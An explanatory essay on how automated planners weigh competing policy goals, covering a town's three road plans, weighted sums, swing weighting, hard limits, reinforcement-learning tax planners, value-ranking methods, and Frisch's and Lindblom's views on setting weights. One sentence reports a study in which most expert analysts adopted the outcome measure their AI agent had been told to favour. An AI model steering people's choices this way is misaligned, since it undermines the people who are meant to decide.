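# Can computers weigh society's values in policy decisions, and who should set the weights?

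## Where do values enter a policy decision that a computer helps to make?

A policy decision is a choice by a public body, such as a town council or a ministry, about how to use its money or legal powers. Most such choices give people more of one thing they want but less of another. A wider road, for example, shortens journeys but increases exhaust fumes. Policy deliberation is the reasoning that leads to the choice, including reasoning about which aims matter and how much.

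Governments already use computers in the work around policy decisions. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 report from the UK Cabinet Office in which 37 per cent of government departments were using AI and another 37 per cent were piloting or planning it, and notes that climate policy has relied on computer simulations for two decades. An automated planner goes further than a simulation. It searches through possible policies and ranks or selects them by an objective that its designers stated or that it learned from data.

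### A town and three road plans

Suppose a town must choose between three road plans. Its two goals, the things it wants for their own sake, are short travel times and clean air. Engineers score each plan from 0 to 100 on each goal, giving 100 to the best of the three plans and 0 to the worst. Plan A, a wide road through the centre, has the fastest journeys and the dirtiest air, so it scores (100, 0). Plan C, which keeps most cars out of the centre, scores (0, 100), and plan B scores (40, 40). A score of 0 means only that a plan is the worst of the three, so the air under plan A might still be fit to breathe.

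All three plans are Pareto-efficient, meaning no other plan on the list is better on one goal and at least as good on the rest. A fourth plan with scores of (30, 30) would not be Pareto-efficient, because plan B beats it on both goals. A resident who cares only about speed and one who cares only about air could agree to drop the fourth plan, but they could not agree on which of the other three to build.

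To choose among the three efficient plans, the town needs a weight for each goal, which is a number for how much that goal counts relative to the other. A formula called the objective function uses the weights to combine each plan's scores into one overall score, and the computer looks for the plan with the highest overall score. Plan A scores highest when most of the weight is on travel time, and plan C when most of it is on clean air.

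A weight measures how much the differences between the options matter, which is easy to confuse with how much a criterion matters in general. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) warns against this confusion, using the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it should carry little weight in this purchase. In the town, likewise, the weight on clean air measures how much the gap between the dirtiest and cleanest plans matters compared with the gap between the slowest and fastest. If the three plans differed by only a trace of soot, even a town devoted to clean air should give it a low weight.

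### Six steps, with facts and values in each

Official guides divide a decision into slightly different steps. *The Green Book (2026)*, from the UK government, describes a cycle of rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. *Helping decision makers frame, analyze, and implement decisions* (2018), from the US Geological Survey, lists context, objectives, alternatives, consequences and deliberation. Six steps cover both lists.

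| Step | Questions of fact in the town | Questions of value in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the goals | What do the law and the budget require? | Does noise count as well? Do people outside the town? |
| Listing the options | What could engineers build here? | Which possibilities deserve study, and what limits may no plan cross? |
| Predicting the effects | How would traffic and pollution change? | What should engineers measure, and which mistake is worse? |
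| Weighing the effects | How far apart are the plans on each goal? | How much does one gap matter against the other? |
| Choosing | Which plan leads under the stated weights? | Should the town accept that result? |
| Answering for the choice | What happened after the road opened? | What counts as failure, and who owes an explanation to whom? |

Evidence can settle a question of fact, at least in principle. For example, roadside instruments can measure how much pollution traffic gives off. A value judgement concerns what is good, fair or worth having, and two people who accept the same measurements can still make different ones.

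Practitioners try to keep evidence and values apart by giving them to different people. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written by the Government Analysis Function for British civil servants, describes a family of methods for scoring options against several conflicting objectives. Subject-matter experts gather the evidence on how each option performs but "should not express preferences in this role". Decision stakeholders supply the preferences and the weights. Runge's slides for the *MNRC SDM Workshop* also advise natural resource managers to break the problem into parts, "separating science from values".

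Facts and values are never completely separate, even in the scores. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of an imaginary crisis call centre, where an increase from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points to an option's score but an increase from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. The number of calls is a fact, but the points reflect how much the stakeholders want the extra calls, and they want the later ones less. Somebody in the town made the same kind of judgement by giving plan B 40 points for travel time when they might have given 60 for the same number of minutes saved.

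Naming the goals involves deciding whose gains and losses count. The UK government's guidance defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. A town that counted only its own residents could record an improvement by moving its fumes to a village downwind. People may also agree on the wording of a goal but disagree about what it means. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) gives the example of a police department that wants to treat all crime equally. It could send officers where crime is highest, to make the most arrests, or it could make sure that a crime in a quiet district is as likely to get a response as one in a busy district. The department could use the same crime forecast for either policy. The paper contrasts public policy with aviation,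 where nearly everybody agrees on both the goal of staying in the air and how to achieve it.

The list of options matters because a plan left off it is never weighed. If the program that drew up the town's list considered only roads, the council will never compare a road with a tram. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) treats this as a form of power in its own right. It argues that authority "often begins before any final decision is made", because a system that defines need, merit or risk also helps determine which futures an institution will recognise and act on.

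### Why prediction needs value judgements too

Even prediction, which seems the safest step for a town to leave to a machine, requires somebody to decide first what the program should predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees. "Good" has no self-evident meaning, so somebody has to choose a measurable target for the software, and different targets can favour different groups of applicants.

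The choice of what to predict can have grave consequences. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American healthcare program that predicted patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their medical need. Its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, because spending reflected need differently in the two groups.

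Zhang and Coston then tested whether language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write, choose the right target when they write prediction software. In one of the three settings, child welfare, an office that screens calls about children needs to know how much risk a child would face without help. Its records include both children who received help and children who did not, so software trained on all of them may rate a child as safe because help worked for similar children in the past. When the request described the task and the data but gave no hint of this problem, the six earlier models never avoided it in child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models avoided it in 23 per cent of child-welfare responses and 2 per cent of healthcare responses. When the request spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the rate rose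 to between 99 and 100 per cent.

The records in those two settings were synthetic, so results with a real agency's files might differ. Still, the jump suggests that the models could write the right code but lacked a statement of the prediction's purpose. That purpose has to come from outside the data. Once an official has stated it, much of the remaining work is technical.

AI programs can choose different measures for the same task if nobody specifies one. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of an AI coding agent the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test, and the agents differed substantially in which measure they used. People may not notice this choice. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92 per cent of expert analysts picked the outcome measure that their AI agent had been told to favour. In the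 town, the choice might be between pollution averaged over all streets and pollution at the school gate. Plan B's 40 points for clean air could become 20 or 60 depending on which measure the software used.

Evidence never makes a prediction certain, so anyone who acts on one risks being wrong, and different mistakes do different kinds of harm. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces it to work that Rudner published in 1953. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) points out that deciding how much each type of error matters is an ethical, political and social judgement before it is a matter of accuracy.

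A modeller in a regional police department told Veale and colleagues about his system for predicting car accidents. It looked almost 100 per cent accurate because hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash, but only one in five of its warnings was right. No one can determine from the records whether foreseeing one accident is worth four wasted patrols. The town's engineers face the same kind of question when they decide how sure they must be before they report that plan A would make the air unsafe, since a false alarm may deprive residents of a useful road and a missed danger may harm some residents' health.

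### From weighing to answering for the choice

The value judgement is explicit in the weighing step, and a small change in it can reverse the result. The UK government's worked example on policies for manufacturing scores four options on four criteria. The leading option beats the runner-up by 85 points to 78.5 under the original weights. When the analysts keep the scores on each criterion the same but raise the heaviest weight from 50 to 60 per cent and reduce two of the others, the runner-up moves ahead by 83 to 82.5.

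The UK government's *Green Book* tells officials to rank the shortlisted options, but says the ranking alone is not enough to make a decision. Officials must also consider effects that cannot be expressed in money, the risks, and how gains and losses fall on different groups and places. They then advise politicians or other decision makers, who set the objectives at the start and must defend the outcome.

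### Four roles for the computer

A computer can enter this sequence in four roles, which leave different amounts of the work to people.

A computer used as a *forecaster* predicts what each option would do. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this. The models predict whether a policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. One case is the October 2022 US ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, which affected chipmakers, foundries and allied governments that its text never names. Predicting all of those effects correctly would still not settle whether the harm to the chipmakers was worth accepting.

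As a *generator of options*, the computer proposes plans. It might search thousands of routes and toll levels and give the council only the Pareto-efficient ones. This requires goals but no weights, so the role looks more neutral than it is, because the choice of goals affects which plans the council sees. If nobody has entered quiet streets as a goal, the program may discard the quietest plan because another is slightly faster and slightly cleaner, and the council will not know that the quiet plan existed.

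An *adviser* recommends one plan or ranks them all, so it must weigh the goals. The Government Analysis Function describes the output of its scoring methods as the decision that should follow if the decision maker is consistent with preferences stated earlier. If the council has stated those preferences, the computer only works out what they imply, but if the weights come from the program's designers or its training data, the recommendation reflects someone else's view of what the town should want. *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (Perello-Moragues and Noriega, 2019) shows how many choices a designer must make. In its scheme for simulating water policy, the aim of a safe supply becomes a set of indicators, such as litres used per person per day and milligrams of nitrate per litre, which a formula then combines. The paper lists which values to include and how to rank them among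 its open research questions.

A *decider* selects a plan that takes effect without any person's approval.

The dispute over machines that weigh society's values is about computers that advise or decide. Computers that forecast or generate options also contain value judgements, as the health program did, but people still weigh the results and choose. *From Prediction to Foresight* holds that policymaking takes more than accurate predictions, and discusses AI as a tool to support human policymakers.

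People often confuse whether a program can weigh goals well, by the standards of the people it is supposed to serve, with whether it has the right to decide for those who will live with the result. A traffic engineer may understand roads better than every councillor, but that does not give the engineer the right to overrule the council, which keeps its right to decide even when it decides badly. Runge (2022), in *Structured Decision Making*, has analysts ask at the outset who the decision maker is and what authority they hold. Zhang and Coston keep the two questions separate in their own field, arguing that even if software estimates a child's risk correctly, it may still be wrong for a welfare office to use it, because it would add to surveillance and to the office's power over families.

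## How does an automated planner turn competing goals into one choice?

For the town's three road plans, the simplest and best-known objective function is the weighted sum:

score = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2

Here s1 is the plan's score for travel time and s2 is its score for clean air. The weights w1 and w2 add up to 1. If the council puts 0.7 on travel time and 0.3 on clean air, plan A (100, 0) scores 70, plan B (40, 40) scores 40 and plan C (0, 100) scores 30. The program therefore recommends plan A, the wide road. If the council swaps the two weights, plan C scores highest, with 70.

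### Adding or multiplying

With a weighted sum, the program will never recommend plan B, whatever weights the council chooses, even though B is Pareto-efficient and is the only plan that does not score lowest on one of the goals. B scores 40 on both goals and the weights add up to 1, so its overall score is always 40. Plan A scores 100 × w1 and plan C scores 100 × w2. At least one of the weights must be 0.5 or more, so either A or C always scores at least 50.

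A graph with travel time on one axis and clean air on the other shows why. Plan B lies below the straight line that joins A and C, and no weighted sum can pick a plan below that line. A better compromise, scoring (55, 55), would lie above the line and win whenever the weight on travel time was between 0.45 and 0.55. Mathematicians call a set of options with a dent like this non-convex.

Suppose the program multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. Plans A and C each get 100 × 0 = 0, plan B gets 40 × 40 = 1,600, and B wins. The predictions about traffic and air are the same as before, but the trade-off rate has changed. This rate is how much of one goal the town would give up for one more unit of the other. In a weighted sum with equal weights, one point of speed always makes up for one lost point of clean air, however dirty the air already is. In a product, the rate depends on the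 plan's scores. For a plan that scores 80 for speed and 20 for clean air, one more point of clean air raises the result as much as four more points of speed. Multiplying therefore favours balanced plans and penalises a plan that does very badly on either goal. Whether the town ought to favour balance is a value judgement, and in this case it matters more than any choice of weights.

One problem with multiplying scores is that the result depends on where zero is set. In the town, zero is just the score given to the worst of the three plans on each goal. Suppose the engineers give the worst plan on each goal 50 points instead, and the best still gets 100. The scores become (100, 50) for A, (70, 70) for B and (50, 100) for C. The products are now 5,000 for A and C and 4,900 for B, so B loses, although nothing about the roads has changed. A weighted sum would rank the plans as it did before,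 because the new scale halves every gap and adds the same amount to every plan. Multiplication makes most sense when zero has a real meaning, such as no income at all.

### Why a weight depends on the range

Without the engineers' points, a program would have to add minutes to tonnes. It could avoid this by rescaling each goal so that the worst option on the list scores 0 and the best scores 1, but then the meaning of a weight would depend on which options are on the list.

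Suppose a council is comparing two new plans. Plan X saves 10 minutes per journey and cuts pollution by 2 tonnes, while plan Y saves 5 minutes and cuts 4 tonnes. The council gives time a weight of 0.6 and pollution a weight of 0.4. Each goal is rescaled so that the best plan gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which gives X a total score of 0.6 and Y a score of 0.4. Then somebody adds plan Z, which saves no time and cuts 3 tonnes. Z is worse than Y on both goals, so nobody would choose it. But adding Z lowers the worst time saving on the list from 5 minutes to 0, which moves Y's 5 minutes from the bottom of the scale to the middle.

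| Plan | Minutes saved | Tonnes cut | Score with X and Y on the list | Score after adding Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | not on the list | 0.2 |

Y now wins, although the council did not change its weights. The weight of 0.6 used to be spread over a gap of 5 minutes and is now spread over 10, so each minute counts half as much. One tonne of pollution was worth about 1.7 minutes before Z was added and is now worth about 3.3. An official who wanted Y could get it chosen by adding a plan that nobody would build.

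Swing weighting is the standard remedy. An analyst asks the council to imagine a plan that is as bad on every goal as the worst plan on the list for that goal, rather than asking how important time is compared with pollution. The council picks the goal it would most like to move from its worst level to its best, and that move, or swing, gets 100 points. The council rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get weights that add up to 1.

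With only X and Y on the list, the council compares a swing of 5 minutes with a swing of 2 tonnes. Ratings of 100 and 67 give the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Adding Z to the list doubles the time swing to 10 minutes. If the council values every minute equally, that swing is now worth three times the pollution swing, and the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. X then scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.625, so X still wins. The analyst could also keep a useless plan like Z from changing the result by fixing the ends of each scale before anyone draws up the list. Neither method guarantees that the council will answer the analyst's questions reliably.

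### Hard limits

A planner doesn't need weights if people turn every goal except one into a limit. The town could require a clean-air score of at least 30 and ask for the fastest plan that meets it. Plan A fails and B is faster than C, so the program picks B. With no limit it would pick A, and with any limit above 40 it would pick C. Each plan can therefore win under some limit, whereas with a weighted sum at least one of them can't win under any weights.

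The council still has to make a value judgement, because someone must set the limit. A limit also implies an extreme trade-off rate. Below it, no saving in time can make up for even one missing point of clean air, and above it, still cleaner air counts for nothing. A limit therefore suits a requirement that the town cannot or will not break, such as a law, a fixed budget or a right it refuses to trade away, but it is a poor fit for a number somebody picked because it sounded reasonable. If the limit were 41, the program would reject plan B for being one point short and choose the slowest plan on the list. When several limits are strict, there may be no plan that meets them all, and people must decide which one to relax.

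### The same measures under seven sets of weights

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that combines a weighted sum, rescaling and limits, and was run with seven sets of weights. It looks for packages of measures against three harms that AI-generated content might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the measures, including 31 against political manipulation. Since a package can include or omit each of those 31, the planner can choose from more than 2 billion packages for that harm.

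That is too many to test, so the program uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random packages, combines parts of the ones that score well, makes a few random changes and repeats until the scores stop improving. Each package's score is its harm reduction plus its public support minus its cost, with a weight on each. To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A language model then rates how severe and how widespread the harm is before and after. The researchers judged the costs themselves, and public support comes from ratings by ordinary participants.

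| Weights on harm reduction, cost and public support | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity on a 5-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |

A government that cared only about reducing harm would receive about 11 measures from this program, while one that chose equal weights would usually receive a single measure. Much of this result comes from how the formula is built. The program adds up the costs of all the measures in a package but averages their public support. Each extra measure therefore makes a package more expensive, but raises its support only if the measure is more popular than the average of those already there. Barnett and colleagues chose an average so that the program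 would not gain points by selecting everything. As a result, equal weights are not neutral and favour short packages.

The meaning of "equal" weights also depends on the scale. The program rescales each quantity by its average and typical spread across 1,000 random packages, so equal weights mean that a typical difference in cost among those packages counts as much as a typical difference in harm reduction. If the public had suggested a few extremely expensive measures, the spread in costs would have been wider and the same weight would have penalised each unit of cost less. The harm estimate also has its own weights, 0.65 for severity and 0.35 for the number of people affected.

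One result shows why limits should be separate from weights. The researchers could mark a measure as nonviable. They did this with a proposal for the government to take legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, because they thought it would violate freedom of speech and of the press. The program excluded nonviable measures as long as cost had some weight, but when that weight was zero, 67 per cent of the runs chose at least one. Barnett and colleagues recommend removing such measures from the list in advance, whatever the weights.

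The study is good evidence that weights can change a recommendation, but much weaker evidence about which package would work, because the harm figures are a language model's estimates of how people would perceive the harm. The model's severity ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.79 on a test set of stories, but nobody checked them against the effects of a real policy. Chance in the search also affected the results. Two thirds of the final packages were unique, and runs with the same weights often ended with different ones.

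Some measures did well under many different weights. A requirement that technology companies be open about how they collect and use data was in 69 per cent of the final packages addressing political manipulation. Policymakers who disagree about the weights might still agree on a measure like that.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a single score "may miss non-convex tradeoffs", as happened with the town's plan B. The alternative is a program that finds the Pareto-efficient packages and lets people choose among them afterwards. The researchers preferred to make users state their weights first, because this puts the priorities on record before anyone sees which package wins. The drawback in the town's case is that a council that stated its weights first would never have seen plan B recommended.

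### Learning a policy by trial in a simulation

So far the planner has started with a forecast for each option. Forecasts are harder to make for taxes, because people may work less or earn their money differently when the rates change. One approach is to simulate the people as well. The planner tries a policy on the simulated people, uses the objective function to score the result after they react, and adjusts towards policies that score higher. This kind of learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning.

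In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), from the software company Salesforce and Harvard, used an automated planner to set income tax in a small simulated world. Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. Each worker learns by trial and error to get the most after-tax income for the least labour. The planner learns to set tax rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue is shared equally among the workers. Much like a real tax office, the planner has data on incomes and trades but not on skills.

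The planner's objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins that the workers hold. Equality is 1 if they all hold the same number and 0 if one worker holds everything. Zheng and colleagues found that the planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than those set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. Compared with having no taxes, the planner's taxes made equality 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower. This is an improvement of about 31 per cent on the planner's objective, since 1.47 × 0.89 is about 1.31, but it would be a loss if productivity were the only goal.

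The formula also weights each worker's coins according to the worker's rank. Suppose the four workers hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. Productivity is 100 and equality, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is 0.667, so the product is 66.7. If the richest worker gets another 10 coins, productivity rises to 110, equality falls to 0.606, and the product is still 66.7. For any four workers, the product equals a weighted sum of their coins in which each coin counts 2 for the poorest worker, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the third and nothing for the richest. The richest worker's earnings affect the score only if taxes or trade pass some of them on to others. People who accept "equality times productivity" as a description of their aims might still object to those four weights.

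This product also leaves out how hard anyone works. The second paper under the same title, by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), added an objective that does subtract labour and called it utilitarian. That word usually means counting everyone's welfare equally, and the first paper had used it that way. In the second paper it meant an average that gives more weight to workers with lower incomes, so that a worker with half the income counts twice as much. A reader could not tell from the label alone which weights the planner had used.

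The 2021 paper compares the planner's taxes with a version of Saez's formula that the researchers had tuned to perform as well as possible. With four workers, the planner's taxes scored 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity and 8 per cent higher on the utilitarian objective. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 per cent and just over 2 per cent. In a much simpler economy, where workers make one decision and economists already know the best tax rates, the planner found almost the same rates, which suggests that the search works well once someone has specified the objective.

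The choice of objective also changed which of the older tax systems scored higher. Saez's taxes always scored higher than a simplified version of US federal income tax on the utilitarian objective, but the federal version often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Nobody can say which of the two is better until somebody has chosen between the objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about the planner's own taxes, and adds that their ranking also depends on people responding only in ways the simulation allows. For example, the simulated workers learned to pay less tax by spreading their income unevenly over the years, but they could not hide income from the tax office.

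Results with real people were less striking. In the 2020 paper, groups of four online workers in the United States played a version of the game for money. The planner's taxes scored about the same as Saez's on equality multiplied by productivity, and better on a measure that gives extra weight to people with less money. The researchers had turned off trading because they found no interface for it that was usable enough. Some players lost income because others blocked their way or trapped them in corners, behavior that the theory of optimal taxation does not cover.

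A government that wanted to adopt such a tax would also struggle to explain it. In the main four-worker setting of the 2021 paper, the highest rates fell on middle incomes, with lower rates on either side. The researchers say the simulation is too complex for an intuitive explanation, so an official could tell a taxpayer only that these rates scored highest. Zheng and colleagues state that their results are not ready for use as real policy, and they repeat the warning in the version published in *Science Advances* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022).

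In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), three of the original researchers and two others extended the approach to weigh deaths against unemployment in the Covid-19 pandemic. They call the study a proof of concept and do not endorse its policies for actual use. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work alongside planners whose objective is to find a way of sharing out money that human players will vote for.

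Two projects from 2025 replaced the planner with a language model. In *TaxAgent*, the model's taxes produced the best social outcome of four simulated systems, including Saez's. In *LLM Economist*, a language model adjusted rates within the current US tax brackets and achieved about the same welfare as Saez's method. The results came from different simulations, and neither shows how the taxes would work in a real economy.

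### Ordering values instead of weighing them

All these planners need numbers for how much each goal matters or where its limit lies. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues developed a method at the University of Liverpool that needs only a ranking of values from most to least important. *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* presents the method, using a British government consultation on how to reduce road deaths as its example.

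The method gives every proposal the same form: in the present circumstances, we should take this action, which will bring about a new situation, achieve a goal and promote a value. An objection has a similar form, except that the action would harm a value. In the example, the values are life, compliance with the law, civil liberties and staying within the budget. Speed cameras should save lives and make more drivers obey the law, but they intrude on privacy. Better driver education should save lives without cameras, but it costs more than the budget allows.

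Questions of fact come first, such as whether cameras would make drivers slow down and whether slower traffic would mean fewer deaths. Pilot studies and accident statistics can help answer these questions, and the authors assume that the answer to both is yes. The ranking of values then settles the remaining conflicts. An objection defeats a proposal unless the value behind the proposal ranks higher than the value behind the objection.

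Suppose the government ranks budget first, then life, civil liberties and compliance. The cost objection defeats driver education, because budget ranks above life. The privacy objection does not defeat the cameras, because life ranks above civil liberties, so the government installs them. If life and civil liberties swap places, the privacy objection defeats the cameras, driver education is still too expensive, and the government does nothing. If the government has enough money to rank life above both budget and civil liberties, both proposals survive. Atkinson and colleagues would then lean towards driver education, because it saves lives without intruding on privacy.

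It is easy to make a mistake when applying a ranking of even four values by hand. The paper says that ranking civil liberties first, followed by budget, life and compliance, would lead to driver education. This contradicts the paper's own rule, under which the objection about cost defeats driver education because budget still ranks above life. A program that applied the rule would have caught the mistake.

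The method records the arguments as well as the result. If the government chooses cameras, the record shows that nobody refuted the privacy objection and that it lost only because life ranked higher. This helps officials anticipate likely criticism and lets critics identify which ranking they would have to dispute. A total score of 70 points would give critics much less detail to challenge.

The method records whether an action promotes a value, harms it or leaves it unchanged, but not by how much. A camera scheme that saved one life would count the same as one that saved a thousand, and a single camera on a motorway would count the same against privacy as cameras on every street. A weighted sum can account for these differences, but only after somebody has put numbers on them.

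## Can the weights be fixed before anyone has seen the outcomes?

A government that uses a weighted sum has to say how much it cares about growth or clean air before it knows what the weights will lead to. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, who shared the first Nobel prize in economics, believed that politicians could do this with help from econometricians, economists who work with statistics and mathematical models. He explained how in *Cooperation between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences*, a lecture he gave at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings in the early 1970s.

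Frisch called the objective function a preference function and defined the goal of economic policy as maximizing it. Its preferences are those of whoever actually holds power, whether a parliament or a junta. The economist Maurice Allais objected to letting the political authority decide society's preferences. Frisch replied in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* that nobody had yet invented any other machinery for steering an economy.

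### The expert, the computer and the politicians

Frisch's expert first drafts a function from what he knows of the country's politics, or of one party's views, and then interviews the politicians to improve it. Frisch wanted the questions to follow a strict plan but feel like conversation, and he thought the politicians need not even notice what the expert was learning from them. The expert then puts the improved function into a computer with a model of the economy, and the computer finds the path of development for the coming years that scores highest on the function.

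The politicians may reject this path and name the parts they would change. The expert then alters the function so that the highest-scoring path comes closer to their wishes, runs the computer again and returns with the result. They repeat this until the politicians are satisfied or the expert has to tell them, politely, that they cannot have everything they insist on at the same time.

Frisch thought this would be worth doing even if it went no further, because each party would have to admit in public what its priorities lead to. But he wanted parliament to negotiate a single function for the whole country. Parliament would then spend most of its time debating that function and its consequences instead of deciding on measures one by one, a method he called "prehistoric". In the town, the council would argue about how many minutes a tonne of pollution is worth rather than about individual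 roads and bus lanes.

### Finding a weight by halving

A minister who is asked how much unemployment matters compared with growth will probably give a vague answer. Frisch instead described two packages of outcomes and asked which one the person preferred. He then repeatedly changed one number, each time to the midpoint between a value at which the person had chosen one package and a value at which they had chosen the other.

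Suppose the right-hand package always has 2 per cent growth and 3 per cent unemployment. The left-hand package has 6 per cent unemployment, and only its growth figure changes. These figures are invented, but the rule for changing the growth figure is Frisch's.

| Question | Growth in the left package | Minister's choice | Where the two packages must be equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | Left | Below 4% |
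| 2 | 2% | Right | Between 2% and 4% |
| 3 | 3% | Right | Between 3% and 4% |
| 4 | 3.5% | Left | Between 3% and 3.5% |
| 5 | 3.25% | Left | Between 3% and 3.25% |
| 6 | 3.125% | Right | Between 3.125% and 3.25% |

The second question has an obvious answer, since both packages have the same growth and the left one has higher unemployment. Frisch kept the question mainly as a check.

After six questions, the expert knows that the minister would be indifferent at about 3.2 per cent growth. An extra 1.2 points of growth (from 2 to 3.2) therefore make up for an extra 3 points of unemployment (from 3 to 6). Dividing 1.2 by 3 gives the trade-off rate, so one point of unemployment is worth about 0.4 points of growth. The expert can now write the function as

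score = growth − 0.4 × unemployment

and both packages score 0.8 at the point of indifference. Frisch noticed that people take longer to answer as they get close to this point, and suggested that an expert could time them with a stopwatch to guess where it lies.

The method also requires fewer interviews. Five goals make ten pairs, but the expert needs to ask about only four well-chosen pairs and can calculate the rest. For example, if a point of unemployment is worth 0.4 points of growth, and a point of growth is worth 2 points of inflation, then a point of unemployment should be worth 0.8 points of inflation. Any of 125 sets of four pairs would work, and the expert can ask the minister about any remaining pair to check whether the answers are consistent.

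### Packages from Santa Claus

Frisch asked the questions in what he called the "Santa Claus" sense. The minister must choose as if both packages were gifts, without thinking about the policies that would produce them. Frisch feared that a minister who thought about policy would slip into doubtful economic reasoning and fail to give a clear answer. Allais had also objected that politicians know no econometrics, and Frisch replied that this was why the expert should ask only about gifts.

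The condition keeps the minister's wishes separate from his beliefs about the economy, which may be wrong. It also helps prevent double counting. A minister might dislike a trade deficit only because he expects it to lead to job losses. If the model already predicts those losses, a separate weight on the deficit would count them twice. Frisch therefore wanted the function to contain mainly things that people can judge without being economists, such as unemployment and prices.

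But people also care about how an outcome comes about. A government could bring unemployment down to 3 per cent by training people, or by cutting off their benefits until they took any job. A minister who wants 3 per cent unemployment might refuse to reach it by cutting benefits. Frisch's expert could add a goal for how the state treats people without work, but he would have to know beforehand that one of the policies raises the issue.

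### An interview at the Norwegian finance ministry

Frisch told the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings about a trial he ran in October 1970 with a senior civil servant in Norway's finance ministry. The official listed 17 things that mattered for the next year's economy, and Frisch used the first five: unemployment, growth, income gaps between regions, consumer prices and the trade balance.

The official's answers were fairly consistent. Frisch got a trade-off rate of 0.675 when he compared unemployment directly with the regional gaps, and about 0.72, or 7 per cent more, when he worked it out from the answers about growth. He thought this agreement was good enough for so few questions.

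One result looked absurd, however. The official was willing to give up a percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch attributed this to the range of figures he had used. At the point of indifference, the packages contained a very large trade deficit, which frightened the official into giving up so much growth to reduce it. The trade balance was also an exception to Frisch's rule about what belongs in the function, since it matters mostly for its effects on other things.

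The official's answer made sense for an economy in serious trouble. But Frisch had assumed that the trade-off rate was the same everywhere, although he knew this was unrealistic over such wide ranges. A planner using that rate would keep giving up a point of growth for every 123 million kroner even after the deficit had disappeared. Frisch could have asked about a narrower range of deficits, but to choose it he would have needed some idea of where the economy would end up, which the computer was supposed to work out afterwards.

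The trial shows that a patient official can answer such questions. It involved one person, who was not a politician, so it does not show that a parliament could agree on a function.

### Choosing values by choosing policies

More than a decade earlier, Charles Lindblom, a scholar of politics and economics at Yale, had argued against setting the weights first. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator in charge of inflation policy. By the textbook method, the administrator would list every value at stake, including full employment, reasonable profits and people's savings, and then calculate how much of each is worth how much of every other. That would take a "prodigious" inquiry into what members of society value. Lindblom would instead have the administrator aim to keep prices level, consider a few other goals and ignore most of the rest.

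Part of Lindblom's case was that people cannot handle so much information. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (Lindblom, 1961), he noted that the US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages and doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons in it. Computers have weakened this part of the argument, since planning programs like Barnett and colleagues' can search billions of options.

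A faster computer does much less to answer Lindblom's argument about values. He held that people find out what they value by choosing between particular things. Someone buying a car does not decide in advance how much beauty is worth compared with speed, and may not think about looks at all until choosing between two cars. Afterwards, the buyer would struggle to describe those priorities except by pointing to the car they chose and the ones they rejected. Lindblom wrote that policy analysts also struggle to say how much inflation they would tolerate for a given fall in unemployment. They can decide once they have particular policies to choose between that offer slightly different amounts of each. In his view, they choose the policy and the values together, and expect to revise those values after living with the results.

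Frisch and Lindblom both distrusted abstract questions about what matters most, and both wanted people to compare small differences between specific options. But Frisch's packages contain only a few figures, while Lindblom's policies come with all their side effects and the means of carrying them out.

Lindblom's critique led him to recommend comparing a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one and expecting further changes later. This advice is separate from the critique. Bendor, in *Incrementalism*, judged that the critique has held up well, including its claims about the limits of individual minds.

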